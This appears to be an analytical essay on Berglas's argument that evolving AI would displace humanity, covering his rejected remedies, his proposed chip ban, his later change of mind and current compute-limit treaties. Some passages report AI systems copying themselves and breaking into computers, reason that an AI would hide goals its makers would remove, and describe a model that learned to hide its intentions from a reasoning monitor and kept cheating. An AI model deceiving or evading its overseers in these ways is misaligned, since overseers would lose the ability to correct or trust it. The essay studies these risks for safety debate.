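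Boudry and Friederich also argue that self-improving AIs would plan their own evolution, so even then selection would not be blind. But this foresight protects people only if the AIs care about people, and if several such AIs compete, those whose plans are best at gaining hardware will still end up with most of it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this kind of evolution by replacing random mutation with deliberate design. Which traits spread still depends on how successfully earlier AIs design and propagate their descendants.

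The dispute has since moved to how secure human control is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher who also separate human breeding from uncontrolled evolution, but think uncontrolled evolution is closer. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeding can go wrong because people can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so.

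Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But an AI, unlike a dog, might know what it is being selected for. Boudry and Friederich had objected that an AI that hides its real aims to pass selection would have to be selfish already, so selection could not be what made it selfish. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but by Omohundro's reasoning, an AI would have a motive to hide any goal that its makers would remove if they found it, even if it weren't selfish.

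Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. Parasites need their hosts, whereas the AIs in Berglas's essay don't need people for anything, so this offers limited reassurance. Those AIs are competitors with people, like one human species living alongside another.

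## What did Berglas think could be done, and why did they change their mind?

If machines would beat people in a competition for hardware, people have to act before that competition starts. In the 2008 essay, Berglas proposes making faster computer chips illegal. They reject the alternatives of switching dangerous machines off, building friendly AI, and using a chain of AIs to control one another. Some years later, Berglas stopped believing a ban on faster chips could work.

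### The remedies Berglas rejected

Berglas argues that people who want to switch off a dangerous machine may not be able to. The machine may belong to a company or a foreign government that wants to keep it running, and a program spread over many computers has no single switch. Some of the developers of the atomic bomb tried to stop it and failed. Locking the machine in a room would not help for long either, because less careful teams would build their own.

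This objection depends only on ordinary rivalry between owners, not on natural selection, and would apply even to a machine with no interest in its own survival.

Berglas calls friendly AI "probably just wishful thinking" because there is "simply nothing in it for the AI". But a friendly AI would not need a reward for helping people, just as parents don't need payment to feed their children. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats benevolence as something to build into an AI's design, and tries to describe the features that would produce it. Berglas's objection holds only if competition would later replace such an AI with a less generous one.

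Berglas reports that Yudkowsky had an answer to that too. The first AI to reprogram itself would have a head start, so if it was friendly, it could stop anyone from creating unfriendly ones. Suppose an AI doubles its ability every week and a rival starts ten weeks later at the same rate. The rival will be about 1,000 times weaker for as long as both keep doubling. With no serious rivals, selection would have little effect, though Berglas doubted that there would continue to be only one AI.

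An unfriendly AI could also get the head start. In the comments on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, one reader pointed out that a friendly AI takes longer to build, and that a lead of a few days might be enough for an unfriendly one to win. In his answer, Yudkowsky explains how a friendly AI could stay in control, but gives no reason to expect that it would come first.

Berglas's better objection, which doesn't depend on selection, is that people would have no idea what such an intelligent machine was thinking. If so, they could not check that it was friendly before relying on it. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's reply to people who conclude that friendly AI is impossible. Yudkowsky says that one ought to study a challenge in the best available detail before declaring it unsolvable, especially when the stakes are high. Berglas spends only a paragraph on the problem.

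The third idea was a chain of AIs, proposed in 2007 by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. People would supervise an AI only slightly more intelligent than themselves, which would supervise a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Each supervisor would have to understand only the next AI in the chain. Berglas doubted that any machine could control one cleverer than itself, "let alone in a chain", and added that the plan went against evolution.

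The first half of that objection does not depend on the second. If each link has a 95% chance of controlling the next, a chain of ten links has about a 60% chance of holding (0.95 to the power 10). Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Armstrong admitted several weaknesses, including that a system might misjudge the mind of a smarter one. They add that people would still need a trustworthy AI at the bottom, which may be no easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence.

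But a weaker machine can supervise a stronger one, at least until the stronger one has a reason to deceive it. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating by reading its written reasoning. When they trained the stronger model to avoid getting caught, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

### The ban on faster chips

Berglas thought that nobody could stop the software from being developed, because once the field was close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the work. Making chips, however, takes large investments, very pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and many kinds of specialists, so a small team could not do it alone. Berglas therefore proposed a moratorium on faster computers, to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power".

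Berglas based their proposal on the example of nuclear fuel. They write that anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can make an atomic bomb relatively easily, but that making the fuel is much harder, and "that is why we are alive today". They also ask whether people would welcome a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, and expect that they would not, because such cars would spread plutonium throughout society.

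The comparison with plutonium is good on one point, because both technologies have a stage that is hard to hide. It is weaker on what people would lose by giving them up. Nobody owned a plutonium-powered car when governments began to control plutonium, but by 2008 hundreds of millions of people owned fast computers. Berglas thought these owners would lose little, a view that matches Berglas's essay on failed software projects.

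A ban on new chips would also come too late if existing machines were already powerful enough, as Berglas suspected. So they write that people would "ideally" make new processors slower and destroy the existing ones. Berglas suggests a processor running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, about what an ordinary desktop had in 1990. They estimate it would be a thousand times weaker than computers were when they were writing, but still able to run nearly all the most useful programs, except perhaps games with elaborate graphics. As a bonus, programmers would have to write smaller and more reliable software.

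Berglas wanted to go this far because of the earlier estimate that 10,000 desktops could match a brain, but does not work out how the limit would change that number. If each machine were a thousand times weaker, it would take 10 million. The limit would therefore weaken the botnets that worried Berglas. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest had up to 350,000 computers. On Berglas's figures, that many 2008 desktops could match 35 brains, but the same number of restricted machines could do only 3.5% of the work of one brain.

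Berglas did not expect the ban to last forever, but thought it might delay annihilation "by a few decades or centuries", giving researchers time to work on friendly AI. This is in some tension with Berglas's view that friendly AI is wishful thinking, but a delay would be worthwhile even if the research failed, because people would be alive in the meantime.

### The change of mind

Berglas kept the proposed chip ban in the ninth draft of January 2012. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note in their survey, citing a personal communication, that Berglas later stopped believing it was possible "to effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI from being created". Berglas had thus given up on every way of preventing AGI, not just the chip ban.

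The survey's history helps date the change. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser invited public comments on a draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* for a week in November 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, issued Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as a technical report in July 2013, and the journal version followed in December 2014. Berglas therefore changed position between January 2012 and December 2014, and probably by July 2013.

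Sotala and Yampolskiy give no reason for the change. The publisher's description of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* doesn't mention a remedy. In extracts from the book that they posted to LessWrong in 2014, Berglas wrote that there was no reason to suggest that Moore's law would end, and that an AGI would at the very least run on ever faster hardware. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) This fits with Berglas having given up on a ban, but it doesn't explain why they did.

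Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected such bans because limits on AI need worldwide cooperation. A single country that refused could cause a catastrophe, and AGI could give that country a huge economic and military advantage. They also found no case of people permanently giving up a technology with as many uses as AGI. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, had offered China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s as precedents. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War.

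This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a permanent ban, but Berglas wanted only a delay. Japan did not give up guns completely, but it made little use of them for about two centuries, which is within the range Berglas hoped for. The need for cooperation is the more serious problem. Japan could neglect firearms because it was at peace and kept most foreigners out, but countries competing over AI can't isolate themselves that way.

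One advantage of limiting hardware rather than banning AGI research is that an inspector can measure a chip's speed without deciding what counts as intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that a regulator would struggle to define what a ban makes illegal, because there is no clear line between AGI and narrower AI.

### Would a chip ban work now?

Berglas was right that few organisations can make the best chips. The essayist Gwern Branwen likewise argued in 2012 that Moore's law depended on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. The industry has since become even more concentrated. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the most advanced processors, and they depend on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers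 have still taken some in, and Chinese companies have worked harder to make their own.

But a limit of 10 megahertz is much harder to enforce than a ban on the next generation of chips. Intel was selling a 16-megahertz processor in 1985, so factories with very old equipment could break the limit. Inspectors would have to watch all of these factories and collect billions of phones, cars and laptops.

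Better software would also weaken the limit. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. At that rate, software improvements would offset a thousandfold cut in hardware, about ten halvings, in less than seven years. Progress would almost certainly be slower under a ban, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The ban would also slow research on friendly AI, much of which now consists of experiments on large models. Berglas had written that limiting hardware need not prevent that research.

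Nobody knows how low a safe limit would have to be. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong writer collects some estimates of the computing power AGI would need. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AGI could probably run on one high-end gaming graphics card, and Yudkowsky thinks a home computer from 1995 would be enough. Byrnes compares simulating a brain neuron by neuron with multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which gives the right answer but takes far more computing than a direct method. These estimates are guesses about the best possible program, which no one has come close to writing. If Yudkowsky is right, though, Berglas's limit leaves little margin, since a typical home computer of 1995 was only about ten times as fast as the limit allows.

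Some people still want a limit like Berglas's. Cogliati (2025) proposes restricting consumer computers to 512 kilobytes of memory and 10 million calculations per second. Cogliati would also restrict connections, perhaps to a single modem sending 1,200 bits per second, which would take almost two hours to transmit one megabyte. Berglas's plan has no limit on connections, so it would not restrict how many weak machines someone could join together.

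In *use computers as powerful as in 1985 or ai controls humans*, a LessWrong writer calculates that an AGI able to gain its independence would very likely need more than two megabytes of total storage. A full simulation of a brain might need a petabyte, about 500 million times as much. The safe limit could be almost anywhere between these two figures, so a government that wanted to be sure would have to set it close to two megabytes.

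### Limits on training

Most current proposals would restrict the very large computations that produce the best AI but leave ordinary computers alone. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, writes in *How to not build AGI* (2025) that "AGI is not inevitable", the opposite of Berglas's later view. Aguirre would have American companies register any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, would prohibit runs of more than 10²⁷, and would cap the speed at which anyone could run an AI at 10²⁰ operations per second.

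MIRI's 2025 draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under international monitoring.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion learned numbers and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per learned number for each fragment, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ in total. Aguirre's cap would allow a run 27 times as large. The cap in MIRI's treaty would allow only one thirty-sixth as much, so it would have prohibited Llama 3.1.

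MIRI's two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so someone could still cheat with a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring, but it would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

Neither plan would starve an AI in Berglas's sense. By Berglas's estimate from speech recognition, 16 H100s can do the work of more than 500 brains, but by the higher estimate, from counting the connections between neurons, they can do about a ninth of the work of one. A LessWrong writer makes a similar point in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, arguing that MIRI seems to have chosen its limits to prevent superintelligence rather than AGI.

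The limits work only while the best AI needs enormous training runs. Berglas thought that "a very few clever insights" might be enough, in which case a small team could stay below any of these thresholds. To prevent this, MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient methods. Berglas had considered such restrictions as hopeless as trying to stop the spread of knowledge, but frontier research now takes large, expensive experiments, so it is easier to find than the small team of programmers Berglas had in mind.

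### Does it matter if machines replace people?

Near the end of the essay, Berglas asks whether AI displacing humanity is worth preventing, and first gives the case for letting it happen. Worms evolved into apes and apes into people, so the step from people to AI could be something to celebrate. People will probably destroy the earth within a few centuries, while an AI might survive for millennia. The argument also holds that love is only a product of evolution and that everything people do is ultimately futile.

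Some writers have seriously defended similar views. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the philosopher Eric Dietrich's argument that people are so cruel to animals and to each other that their extinction would not matter if machines kept only humanity's good side. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argues that more intelligent beings would be better ones, and that the fate of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. But the size of the galaxy would then make any machines on the same planet irrelevant too.

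Bostrom replies that intelligence can exist without value. A civilisation of very intelligent machines might not be conscious, or might have no use for humour, friendship, music or play. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people have many faults but could improve without anyone having to die.

Berglas's own answer is personal. "All very clever", they write, but they have two little daughters whom they love very much. They say this love may come from evolution but is real to them, and that AI means their daughters' death, "so it matters to me". They suspect it matters to the reader too.

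This is a good reply to the claim that love is an illusion, because knowing why people love their children doesn't give anyone a reason to stop. Berglas also doesn't have to show that human extinction is bad from every point of view, because they denied in the 2014 forum discussion that moral values are objective or universal.

However, the answer doesn't cover every way machines might replace people. If people had fewer children over several centuries while machines took over their work, nobody's daughters would have to die. Love for particular children is a reason to protect them and perhaps their own children, but it is a much weaker reason to protect people a thousand years from now. It does fit the remedy Berglas had proposed, because a ban that held for only eighty years could have let Berglas's daughters live out their lives, even though it would have failed to save humanity.
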